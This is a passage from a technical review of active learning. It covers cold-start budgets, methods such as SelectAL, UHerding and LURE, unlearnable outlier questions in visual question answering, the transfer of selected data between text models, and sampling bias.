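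A larger starting set trains a model that is better at guiding selection, but leaves fewer labels for the examples that model selects. Much of the earlier theory avoids this trade-off by assuming that the guiding model uses none of the label budget. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, count its labels toward the budget and train the final model on everything labelled. They found that a starting set of intermediate size works best, and they found the same trade-off in diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays.

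### Choosing a strategy by budget

A developer rarely knows whether a budget of 1,000 labels is low or high for a given task. Hacohen and Weinshall's method, SelectAL, tries to find out from the labels already collected:

1. It makes three reduced copies of the labelled set, each missing about 5% of the examples. One copy loses typical examples, one loses atypical examples and one loses random examples, in equal numbers from each class.
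2. It trains a network on each copy and measures accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some labelled examples for testing.
3. It finds the copy with the lowest accuracy, since that one has lost the most valuable kind of example, and selects the next batch with a strategy that seeks more of that kind.

The test approximates the slopes in the two-region model by removing labels, so it needs no new labels. In the reported experiments, SelectAL used a method that selects typical examples in the first three rounds, random selection in the fourth, and then BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity. It matched the better strategy at both low and high budgets. At 8,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the results were similar, with random selection at 76.0%, TypiClust at 75.7% and BADGE at 76.5%.

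The test compares small differences in accuracy between models trained on few labels, so noise is a serious problem. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (*Uncertainty Herding*, 2024) tried to reproduce the test without access to the original code. They got inconsistent estimates of the budget regime and much worse performance than Hacohen and Weinshall reported.

Their own method, UHerding, shifts gradually from representative to uncertain examples. It selects a set S that maximises the average over the pool of

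U(x) · (similarity of x to the nearest example in S),

where U(x) is the model's uncertainty about x. Two automatic adjustments produce the shift. The first softens the model's predictions until its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out labels. A poor model then becomes almost equally unsure about everything, so U(x) is nearly constant and only coverage matters. The second sets the distance at which two examples count as similar to the smallest distance between any two labelled examples. As labels accumulate this distance shrinks, until each new example covers little more than itself and uncertainty decides the choice.

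The table gives average gains over random selection, in percentage points. MaxHerding is the same method without uncertainty.

| Method | CIFAR-10, low budget | CIFAR-10, high budget | ImageNet, low budget | ImageNet, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin sampling | −0.4 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | −0.8 | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +0.1 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| UHerding | +5.5 | +3.0 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

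UHerding was the only method to beat random selection at every budget on all five datasets tested. At low budgets, almost all of its gain comes from coverage, since MaxHerding does nearly as well. Margin sampling scores only 0.4 points below random selection on CIFAR-10. The main drawback of using it there is missing the 5 points that a representative selection would have gained.

### What pretrained representations change

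On ImageNet, margin sampling beat random selection even at the low budget. The classifier in that experiment used features from a network pretrained on unlabelled images, while the CIFAR-10 networks started from random parameters. With good features, a model needs far fewer labels before it can usefully guide selection.

In *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (2024), Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and added 100 labels per round on CIFAR-100. Accuracy after the first round was 72.4% when the labelled images came from the centres of clusters and 48.0% when they were chosen at random. Missing classes again explain much of the gap, because 100 random images cover only about 63 of the 100 classes. When all later batches were random, the clustered start's advantage shrank to 3.7 points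 by the fourth round and 0.4 by the eighth.

After a random first batch, one round of margin sampling beat a second random batch by about 5 points, so the cold-start problem had largely disappeared for that method on this dataset. It persisted for entropy sampling, which uses a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over all the classes. Even from a clustered start, entropy sampling reached 84.0% after eight rounds, compared with 86.4% for random selection and 88.3% for margin sampling.

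Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, divide active learning into an early phase that favours typical examples, a middle phase that favours coverage and a late phase that favours uncertainty. They estimated that on CIFAR-100 the phases changed at 6,700 and 37,900 labels in ordinary training, and at 700 and 11,000 with pretrained features. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the statistical criterion used to choose the number of phases favoured five over three. But the shift is large, and even with pretraining the early phase lasts for several hundred labels.

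Representative selection also depends on the features. Machnio and colleagues found that, with the same budget on 100 ImageNet classes, TypiClust barely beat random selection with one set of pretrained features and exceeded 50% accuracy with another. The problem is more serious for medical images, which look little like the photographs that most of these pretrained models were trained on. *MedCAL-Bench* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 pretrained models with seven methods for choosing a first batch, on seven medical datasets. Random selection was competitive on every dataset and beat some of the methods. On spleen scans, the average Dice score was 64.2 with the best feature extractor and 45.3 with the worst, although the features were used only to choose which images to label. The worst extractor was the same version of DINOv2 that had worked well on CIFAR-100.

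Six of the seven methods could beat random selection on every dataset, given the right feature extractor. But finding the right one requires labels, so the validation paradox applies here too.

Results for text are also mixed. *Modeling Data Diversity for Joint Instance and Verbalizer Selection in Cold-Start Scenarios* (2025) reports accuracies for a pretrained language model fine-tuned on 32 labels. Uncertainty sampling was slightly better than random selection at telling positive film reviews from negative ones (82.4% vs. 81.8%), but worse at predicting which of five ratings a Yelp review gave (46.6% vs. 48.9%). The paper's own method, which selects for diversity, reached 89.5% and 53.3% on the two tasks.

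Researchers are still working on how to choose the first batch, and *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) again uses pretrained features to do so. Even when selection improves the average result only slightly, it may make results more consistent. In *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, a first batch selected by clustering matched or slightly beat a random one and reduced the standard deviation of the Dice score from 2.9 points to 0.8. A project labels its first batch only once, so avoiding an unlucky draw can matter more than a small average gain.

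## Visual question answering: selecting questions models cannot learn

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, such as "What is the man holding?" Active learning does badly on this task even when it starts with hundreds of thousands of labels, so the cold start can't be the main reason. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, traced the failure to questions that their models could not learn to answer even after training on the whole pool.

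### Seven methods against random selection

Karamcheti and colleagues used two large datasets, VQA-2 and GQA. Their VQA-2 pool had 400,000 questions written by people, with 3,130 possible answers. Their GQA pool had 900,000 computer-generated questions, many of which require several steps of reasoning. Most earlier successes of active learning were on much smaller problems, so they also made two small datasets from VQA-2. VQA-Sports has 5,000 questions and VQA-Food has 4,000, and each dataset has only 20 possible answers.

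They trained five models, from logistic regression to LXMERT, a large network pretrained on images and text. The public version of LXMERT had been pretrained on questions from these datasets, so its developers gave them a version pretrained without those questions.

The paper counts eight selection strategies, one of which is random selection. Four of the other seven use uncertainty: least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off, and BALD, which selects the questions on which those runs disagree most. The remaining three are versions of k-center selection that measure distance between images, between questions, or between combinations of the two. Starting sets ranged from 5% to 50% of the pool, and each round added another 10%. The main results were:

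| Dataset | Starting set | Active learning compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-Sports | 500 | Level or worse, with one slight win |
| VQA-Food | About 400 | Level or worse, with one win |
| VQA-2 | 40,000 | About level |
| VQA-2 | 200,000 | Closer than with smaller starting sets, but no win |
| GQA | 90,000 | Level or slightly worse |

Both wins came from least-confidence selection with the same simple network. That network's results varied most between training runs, so the wins may be luck. On VQA-Sports, every method tested with LXMERT did worse than random selection.

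### Three other explanations

Karamcheti and colleagues considered three familiar problems before they examined the data. They tested for a cold start by varying the size of the starting set. Larger sets helped, but no method beat random selection on VQA-2 even with 200,000 labels, which is strong evidence against a cold start as the explanation.

Another possibility is that each batch contained many near-copies. K-center selection is designed to prevent this, and it did no better. The researchers ran it exactly on the small datasets but only approximately on VQA-2, where a full run would have taken up to nine days. For the approximation, they compressed the data and updated the distances once every 2,000 selections, so some near-copies could still end up in the same batch.

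The models might also have been poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match their accuracy. Karamcheti and colleagues addressed this with the two methods that switch off parts of the network, which should give better uncertainty estimates. This is their weakest test, because such methods don't guarantee good calibration. *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration* (Lakshmi Narayanan and Machireddy, 2025) trains for calibration directly and reports selections that match or beat those of more complex methods.

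But calibration alone would not solve the problem if some questions are unlearnable. Suppose a model answers only 10% of questions about written text correctly. If it is perfectly calibrated, its confidence in its answers to these questions is 10%, so least-confidence sampling selects them first.

### Dataset maps and collective outliers

To see what the methods were selecting, Karamcheti and colleagues used dataset maps, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dataset Cartography*. A map records how a model's prediction for each example changes during training. If pₑ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after pass e, and there are E passes, the two coordinates are:

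- confidence, μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ
- variability, σ = √[(1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²]

Three invented questions illustrate the main regions of a map:

| Region | Probability of the correct answer after each pass | Confidence | Variability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.148 |
| Hard to learn | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

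In the text datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped, hard-to-learn examples often had wrong labels. In the question-answering datasets, 25–30% of examples were hard to learn, far too many for labelling errors to explain.

Karamcheti and colleagues identified these examples as *collective outliers*, groups of similar examples that differ from the rest of the data and that the model cannot learn. In VQA-2, one group requires reading text in the image ("What is the first word on the black car?"). Another requires outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's hood stands for. In GQA, some questions are underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things, and others require more reasoning steps than the models could manage.

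In a check of 100 random hard-to-learn examples, all belonged to these groups, which suggests that the groups cover nearly the whole region. The evidence would be more convincing if we also knew what share of easy questions fit the same descriptions, since a question about a shelf can be underspecified and still have an obvious answer.

Karamcheti and colleagues called an example "impossible" if the model's confidence in the correct answer was below 0.25. The maps also showed that active learning selected a large share of impossible examples in its early rounds and turned to easier ones only as the impossible ones ran out. Random selection took each kind in proportion to its share of the pool.

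The methods select the same questions for different reasons. Uncertainty-based methods pick them because the model can't answer them, which makes their uncertainty scores high. K-center selection picks them because they differ from the labelled examples, and it keeps picking them because the model never learns to represent them well.

### What happened when the outliers were removed

If outliers cause the failure, removing them should improve active learning. Karamcheti and colleagues ranked the pool by confidence multiplied by variability, removed the examples with the lowest products, and reran the experiments. After they removed 50% of the pool, active learning reached the same accuracy as random selection with as few as a third to a half as many labels. The advantage was smaller after they removed 25%, and smaller still after 10%.

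The ranking does not isolate outliers perfectly. Outliers make up at most 30% of the pool, so at least two fifths of the examples in the largest removal were not outliers. Many of these were probably very easy questions, whose variability is close to zero. Removing easy questions should help random selection more than uncertainty sampling, which already avoids them, so their removal is unlikely to explain uncertainty sampling's advantage.

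Outliers are a less convincing explanation for the results on the two small datasets, VQA-Sports and VQA-Food. These have fewer hard-to-learn questions, yet active learning still rarely beat random selection. The methods chose the hardest questions available, and the researchers think that even moderately hard ones hindered the models.

Part of the study also left little room for improvement. With half of VQA-2 labelled, adding the other 200,000 labels raised accuracy by only about 2 points, so even a method that needed far fewer labels would barely have improved accuracy. But this can't explain why LXMERT did worse with active learning than without it, or why removing outliers helped.

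### Uncertainty that more labels cannot reduce

A model may be unsure because it has seen too few examples, or because the question has no single answer. More data would reduce the first kind of uncertainty, called *epistemic*, but not the second, called *aleatoric*. An active learner should request labels for examples where its uncertainty is epistemic.

A common way to separate them is to train several networks, or run one network several times with random parts switched off, and compare the predictions. Entropy then splits into two parts:

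entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between them.

The average entropy is meant to capture irreducible uncertainty, and the disagreement, which is the BALD score, is meant to capture the reducible kind. For example, take two networks and two questions:

| Question | Network A | Network B | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
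|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is on the shelf? | 50% book, 50% vase | 50% book, 50% vase | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| What animal is this? | 100% dog | 100% wolf | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The averaged prediction is split evenly in both cases, so least confidence and total entropy give both questions the same score. More labelled pictures of dogs and wolves would resolve the uncertainty about the second question but not the first, so BALD is correct to rank the second higher.

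In practice, the two estimates are hard to separate. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used ImageNet to test twelve methods that produce both. For every method, the rank correlation between the estimates was at least 0.78, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in that dataset, but by the researchers' estimate this accounts for no more than 0.45.

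Even perfect separation of these two quantities might not identify every unlearnable question. A question about the word on the black car has one correct answer, which a person can read from the image. The uncertainty comes from the model, whose image features were built for recognising objects. More labels of the same kind do little to reduce it, but using a model that can read would help. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that supposedly irreducible uncertainty can fall when the input gains new features. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), how much uncertainty is reducible depends on the question, the learning method and how the data are gathered.

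Disagreement is also an incomplete measure of what a model hasn't learned. *Position* (2025) argues that such estimates neglect bias, the systematic error built into a model. If every version of a network makes the same error, comparing the versions may not expose it. Still, in the experiments in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, BALD selected better training data than total entropy did, even though it was a poor estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear.

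### Can an active learner avoid the outliers?

The removal experiment is useful as a diagnosis but not as a practical method, because building the map required the correct answer to every question in the pool. A developer who had those answers would not need active learning. The map also depends on the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that similar networks produce similar maps, but that the same example can fall in different regions.

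The diagnosis does apply to another task. In *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They combined three datasets into a pool of 60,000 examples and used each method to select 4,000 for training. They then repeated the experiment after removing the quarter of the pool with the lowest product of confidence and variability. The table shows each method's lead over random selection in percentage points, averaged over five runs. MNLI is a separate dataset used only for testing.

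| Test set | Averaged entropy, full pool | Averaged entropy, after removal | BALD, full pool | BALD, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| ANLI | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| WANLI | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| MNLI | +1.2 | +3.6 | −0.1 | +1.6 |

Seven of the eight comparisons moved in favour of active learning. Most of the changes are no larger than the variation between runs, so their consistent direction matters more than the size of any one change. A method that selects for representativeness did not improve overall, which fits the idea that it is mainly uncertainty sampling that selects outliers.

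Removing all hard examples would be a mistake, however. When Snijders and colleagues trained only on hard and impossible examples, accuracy on SNLI was 34%, no better than guessing among three answers. But on ANLI, where many questions involve long passages or arithmetic with dates, a mix of medium and hard examples reached 39.1%, compared with 36.9% for easy and medium ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues found a larger benefit from hard examples on WinoGrande, a test of common sense with carefully checked labels. Training on the hardest-to-learn third gave 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third. A useful filter therefore has to separate hard examples from impossible ones before anyone labels them.

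Zhang and Plank (2021), in *Cartography Active Learning*, tried to do this with a small map of 500 or 1,000 labelled texts. They used it to train a second classifier to predict whether the main model would learn an unlabelled text, then selected texts near the border between learnable and unlearnable. The method beat random selection on two datasets, but so did ordinary least-confidence selection, so these datasets did not have the problem the method was meant to solve. The second classifier's accuracy was close to chance for the first few rounds.

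Other recent filters target examples that don't belong to the task. *SAMOSA* (2025), for instance, selects from pools that contain irrelevant images. Such a filter might not reject a question about the word on a car, because that question is a legitimate part of visual question answering.

Active learning can work with newer vision-language models. In *Towards Multimodal Active Learning* (2025), a method for choosing which images and texts to pair did as well with 15% of a dataset as random selection did with 25%. But the task was matching images to captions, which don't usually require outside knowledge.

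Lan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, come closer to the original problem. They used newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA 1.6, and datasets in which ten people answered each question and said how sure they were. Training on questions people were unsure about gave worse results than training on the same number of questions they were confident about. The difference was marginal on the standard accuracy measure and clear only on the researchers' own measure, which multiplies accuracy by the annotators' confidence.

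The HaDola method starts with human labels for a random 5% of the data. It uses those labels to estimate which other questions would leave people unsure, discards those questions, and has the model label the rest. Replacing this selection with random samples lowered the score by 3.6 to 4.5 points across two models and two datasets.

This is good evidence that a small labelled sample can guide a filter, but the filter targets only some of the original outliers. People are usually sure about a word they can read on a car, so a filter based on human doubt would not flag a question about it. Current models can often read such words, which may have made these questions learnable. HaDola's advantage may also come partly from avoiding questions that the model would label wrongly, a risk that doesn't arise when people supply every label.

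## Text classification: biased samples and data reused by a second model

A labelled dataset often outlasts the first model trained on it. This is a problem for active learning, because the examples most useful to one model may not be the most useful to its replacement. A random sample isn't tied to any model. In several experiments on text, models trained on data selected by a different model performed worse than models trained on random data.

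### Selecting with one model and training another

In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) selected data with one model and then trained another, the *successor*, on it. They used three text classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which separates texts with a flat boundary based on their words; a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short phrases; and an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text word by word.

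The four classification datasets contain 3,775 to 10,662 texts each. In three of them, the model must tell positive from negative film reviews, positive from negative customer reviews, or subjective from objective statements. In the fourth, TREC, it must sort questions into six types. Two more datasets, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes, test named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations.

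Each selector started with a random 2.5% of the pool. It chose further examples by uncertainty, by disagreement among ten models trained on resampled data, or, for the neural networks, by BALD. The researchers then trained every successor on every selected set and on random sets of the same size, and averaged ten runs. These are some of the accuracies for uncertainty sampling with 20% of the pool labelled:

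| Dataset | Successor | Random data | Chosen by SVM | Chosen by CNN | Chosen by LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LSTM | 67.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Subjectivity | LSTM | 86.7 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| TREC questions | CNN | 76.1 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Customer reviews | CNN | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 | 71.5 |

On film reviews, the LSTM did about as well on its own selections as on random data, but lost 2.1 points when trained on the SVM's. On TREC, the CNN gained from all three models' selections, and slightly more from the other two models' than from its own. The worst result was for a CNN trained on customer reviews that the LSTM had chosen by disagreement, which reached 65.2%, almost 9 points below random selection.

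Counting the published results across all three selection methods and both budgets (10% and 20% of the pool) gives the following:

| Dataset | Own selections beat random | Another model's selections beat random |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6 of 16 | 11 of 32 |
| Subjectivity | 16 of 16 | 19 of 32 |
| TREC questions | 7 of 16 | 8 of 32 |
| Customer reviews | 10 of 16 | 10 of 32 |
| All four | 39 of 64 | 48 of 128 |

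On average, models trained on data they had selected themselves scored about 0.1 points higher than with random selection, while models trained on another model's selections scored about 0.7 points lower. Active learning therefore helped very little here, even when the model stayed the same. At least one selection method beat random in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and budget, but a practitioner has to choose the method in advance.

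The cold start probably contributed to the losses on TREC. The starting set had only about 120 questions, and the rarest question type makes up 1.6% of the data, so the selector started with about two examples of it. None of the 16 transfers between models beat random selection with 10% of the pool labelled, but 8 did with 20% labelled.

Selection worked better for named-entity recognition, where all but one of the selected sets beat random data and the other tied with it. On OntoNotes, for example, a conditional random field, an older statistical model for labelling sequences, scored 77.6 when trained on random data, 79.1 on its own selections and 78.7 on those of a neural network. This may be because many sentences contain no names, or only easy ones, so a random sample wastes labels on sentences that any reasonable selector would skip.

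### The same mismatch in pretrained models

Pretrained language models start with much more knowledge in common, which might make their selections more interchangeable. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, tested this with three such models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They labelled 1,500 texts from each of four datasets, 50 at a time, and repeated every experiment with 20 different starting sets. The table compares the average height of the learning curve with that of random selection:

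| Part of the learning curve | Successor | Better than random | No significant difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Same model | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| All of it | Different model | 40 | 15 | 17 |
| Without the first 500 labels | Same model | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| Without the first 500 labels | Different model | 56 | 11 | 5 |

Changing the model still increased the risk of a loss, but most of the losses came early. Over the whole curve, data chosen by entropy did worse than random data in 11 of 24 transfers, while data chosen by BADGE did so in only 2. Without the first 500 labels, the counts fell to 3 for entropy and 0 for BADGE.

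Jelenić and colleagues also measured how much two models' selections differed. They matched each example in one model's batch to a similar example in the other's and averaged the distances between the pairs. Data transferred better when the two models chose similar examples at each stage, but the rank correlations were weak, between −0.11 and −0.38.

Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, found a clearer effect of similarity between the model that selects the data and the model trained on it. They selected data with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. BERT did as well when trained on this data as on data it had selected itself, but ELECTRA did noticeably worse than on its own selections. DistilBERT's predictions are uncertain on much the same texts as BERT's, so the two select similar data.

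To fix this, they train BERT on the selected data and use it to label the rest of the pool. After filtering out labels that are probably wrong, they train the successor on everything that remains. This removed most or all of the loss from changing models. It also gives the successor far more data, much of it from parts of the pool that the selector passed over. Randomly chosen labels could train BERT for the same purpose, so the recovery alone doesn't show that active selection was worth the effort.

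Selected data can also help models that write text. *An Active Learning Framework for Inclusive Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) used a cluster-based method to collect examples of replies to hate speech. Training Mistral 7B on these examples raised its share of effective replies from 85.8% with standard fine-tuning to 89.3%, even though Mistral had not guided the selection. Its error rate also became more even across the groups that the hate speech targeted. This suggests that a selector that looks for variety can find examples useful to other models. On a separate task, rewriting offensive text, actively selected data gave other models only modest gains, but their scores were already very high.

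### How selection changes what training minimises

A model trained on another model's selections learns from a sample that neither represents the population nor suits its own weaknesses. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, set out the first of these problems mathematically. The *loss* L(y, f(x)) measures how wrong a model's prediction f(x) is when the correct label is y. The goal is to minimise the *population risk*, which is the average loss over the whole population:

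r = E[L(y, f(x))].

Most labels are unknown, so training minimises the average over the M selected examples instead:

R̃ = (1/M) Σ Lₘ.

For a fixed model and a random sample, the expected value of R̃ equals r. An active learner tends to select difficult examples, so R̃ is usually too high, and minimising it is a somewhat different problem from minimising r. Pruning a labelled dataset by difficulty changes the average loss in a similar way.

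Farquhar and colleagues correct the average by giving less weight to examples that were more likely to be selected. They call the result the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE:

R_LURE = (1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, with vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

N is the size of the pool, and qₘ is the probability of drawing the m-th selected example at the moment it was drawn. In a random draw, each of the N − m + 1 remaining examples has probability 1/(N − m + 1), so the bracketed term is zero and every weight is 1. For a single draw, the formula reduces to v = 1/(Nq).

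Suppose a pool has ten examples. Eight are easy, with a loss of 0.1, and two are hard, with a loss of 1.0. The true average is (8 × 0.1 + 2 × 1.0)/10 = 0.28. A selector now draws one example, and each hard example is four times as likely to be drawn as each easy one:

| Kind | Number | Loss | Probability of each (q) | Weight 1/(10q) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 0.1 | 1/16 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
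| Hard | 2 | 1.0 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The eight easy examples together have a probability of one half, and so do the two hard ones. The expected loss without weights is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.55, almost twice the true average. With weights it is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.28, which equals the true average.

The weighted estimate is also more precise than a random draw. A random draw gives 0.1 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The weighted draw gives 0.16 or 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If each hard example were ten times as likely to be drawn as an easy one, in proportion to its loss, every weighted draw would give exactly 0.28. A real selector can only estimate the losses, but it can still be more precise than random sampling if its estimates are good.

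This makes the correction useful for testing a finished model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used one language model to choose which test examples to label for another. They drew examples in proportion to their expected loss and corrected the average with LURE. This reduced error by a median of 32% compared with random testing. The model choosing the examples could be ten times smaller than the model being tested, so a mismatch between models does much less harm here than in training.

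The method did badly on one dataset of film-review sentences with many incorrect labels. A good selector predicts a low loss for a mislabelled example, so it rarely draws one. When it does, the loss and the weight are both high, which can make the whole estimate inaccurate.

### Why the correction can fail in training

If sampling bias were the main reason active learning loses to random selection, correcting it during training should help. Farquhar and colleagues found that it did help linear regression. They fitted a straight line to data that didn't lie on one, so the best fit depended on how many examples came from each region. Active selection took too many unusual points, which pulled the line towards them. Weighting the examples to correct this bias moved the line back close to the best fit for the whole pool.

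The correction did not help neural networks. The researchers trained a network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using an unbalanced dataset with some wrong labels. LURE removed the bias from the estimated loss, but the trained network was slightly worse on test images. In three variations, including one with a balanced set of digits and one with clothing images, the correction made little difference or made results slightly worse.

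They attribute this to a second bias in the opposite direction. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. This *overfitting bias* is the population risk minus the corrected training loss. Active selection makes the training loss too high, so the two biases can partly cancel.

In the ten-example pool, selection raises the expected loss from 0.28 to 0.55. Suppose that memorising the training examples then lowers the average loss by 0.25. The uncorrected training loss would be 0.30, close to the true 0.28, but a corrected loss that fell by the same amount would be only 0.03, leaving almost nothing for further training to reduce. On this account, the difficult examples act as a kind of regularisation.

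The measurements fit this explanation. In linear regression, overfitting bias was small compared with sampling bias, so removing the sampling bias helped. For the network trained on digits, the two biases were about equal in size and opposite in sign. For clothing images, overfitting bias was much larger, so correcting the sampling bias could make little difference.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested whether overfitting had hidden the benefit of LURE by using networks that overfit less. A depth uncertainty network averages the predictions of shallow and deep networks and relies more on the shallow ones when data is scarce. If overfitting had hidden the benefit, LURE should have helped these networks. In experiments on regression datasets, each repeated 40 times, LURE made almost no difference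 to test performance.

This result counts against the cancellation account, but not decisively. The paper's introduction describes the bias from selection as larger than the bias from overfitting, but one passage in the results describes it as smaller. If that passage is right, Farquhar and colleagues would predict the lack of improvement.

Murray and colleagues also object that the two biases cannot cancel as proposed. They attribute overfitting to variance, meaning that the trained model depends too much on which examples it received. Error from variance adds to error from bias and cannot offset it. In their view, LURE removes some bias but adds about as much variance, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate training. If half the examples have a weight of 1.6 and half have 0.4, the usual formula for effective sample size makes 100 of them worth about 74 equally weighted ones.

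This need not contradict the finding that LURE can reduce variance, which concerns the estimated loss of a fixed model, where examples with high losses get low weights. Training changes the losses, so the advantage may disappear. More simply, the weights may not matter if a network can fit every labelled example perfectly, because the total loss is then zero whatever the weights are.

Overfitting still seems to matter for active learning in other ways. In *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021), depth uncertainty networks did better than alternatives on 10 of 15 datasets. Compared with networks that use dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), they tended to overfit less only on the datasets where they also performed better.

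### A region the learner never samples

No weighting can correct for examples that had no chance of being selected. LURE is unbiased only if every remaining example has some probability of being drawn, but most active learners simply take the highest scores. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show how such a learner can go permanently wrong. Their data lie in four groups along a line:

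| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Negative on the left half, positive on the right half |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The classifier is a threshold that labels everything to its right as positive. The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It misclassifies only the left half of group 3, for an error of 2.5%.

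The learner starts with a few random labels and then always queries the point closest to its current threshold. With ten starting labels, there is a 35% chance that all come from the two large groups. The threshold then falls in the middle, inside group 3, and every later query also comes from group 3. The learner eventually separates group 3 perfectly but labels all of group 2 negative, for an error of 5%. More queries never correct this, because the points in group 2 are never the closest to the threshold. Out of 1,000 random labels, about 50 would come from group 2, enough to reveal the mistake.

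The learner errs by trusting a single threshold. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes methods that keep every threshold still plausible given the labels so far, and query points on which these thresholds disagree. If the first labels come only from the two large groups, any threshold between them is plausible, so these methods can still query points in group 2.

Dasgupta and Hsu propose a different remedy, which divides the pool into clusters, samples at random within each, and takes more labels from clusters where the labels are mixed. This can still lose to random sampling if a mixed cluster cannot be divided into purer ones. In their example, two clusters are the same size, and the less common label makes up 5% of the first and 50% of the second. The method takes ten times as many labels from the second, even if only the first can be improved. Labeling the unlearnable questions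 in visual question answering is wasteful in much the same way.

A safeguard that needs fewer resources is to choose some of each batch at random. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this to give every example a chance of selection, which LURE requires. The learner in the four-group example would also eventually select examples from group 2.

### How much sampling bias explains

A biased sample is not necessarily worse than a random one. In *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) ran 2,304 experiments on eight text datasets with 120,000 to 3.6 million examples each. In the experiment that varied batch size, uncertainty sampling with FastText, a small and fast neural classifier, significantly outperformed random selection at every size. The selected data was far from representative. On a set of news articles, it included 71% of the examples that fix the position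 of an SVM's boundary, compared with 9% for random selection.

Prabhu and colleagues also used the selected data to train ULMFiT, a larger pretrained language model, and reached state-of-the-art accuracy with between a fifth and a fortieth of the full data. Their budgets were far larger than those of Lowell and colleagues. On their smallest dataset, FastText selected 600 texts per round and about 23,000 in all, while Lowell and colleagues' largest budget for customer reviews was about 600 labels in total. A selector trained on thousands of texts has a better chance of finding a decision boundary that other models share.

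Uncertainty sampling did worse with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts how often each word appears in each class. Its batches were less balanced between classes, and in some experiments it did worse than random selection. Unusual texts distort the word counts directly, so naive Bayes would be expected to be sensitive to sampling bias. Similarly, in the ImageNet experiments of Emam and colleagues, unbalanced selections lost to random ones mainly when the researchers trained only the final layer, which is a simple classifier on fixed features.

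Sampling bias is therefore a good explanation for why simple models lose to random selection and why some methods fail to discover part of the population. It is a weaker explanation for why flexible neural networks lose, because removing the bias from their training loss has not improved them. It also fits poorly with the transfer results of Lowell and colleagues. On sets chosen by other models, the LSTM beat random selection in only 9 of 40 cases, while the simpler SVM did so in 20 of 48. The LSTM may have lost more often because the examples that were informative for the selecting model were not informative for the LSTM.

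Selection can also do harm when the average over a biased sample still favours the right answer. In the high-dimensional proof by Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, margin sampling loses to random selection even though the true boundary classifies every selected example correctly.

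## Data pruning: why keeping the hardest examples fails at high pruning rates

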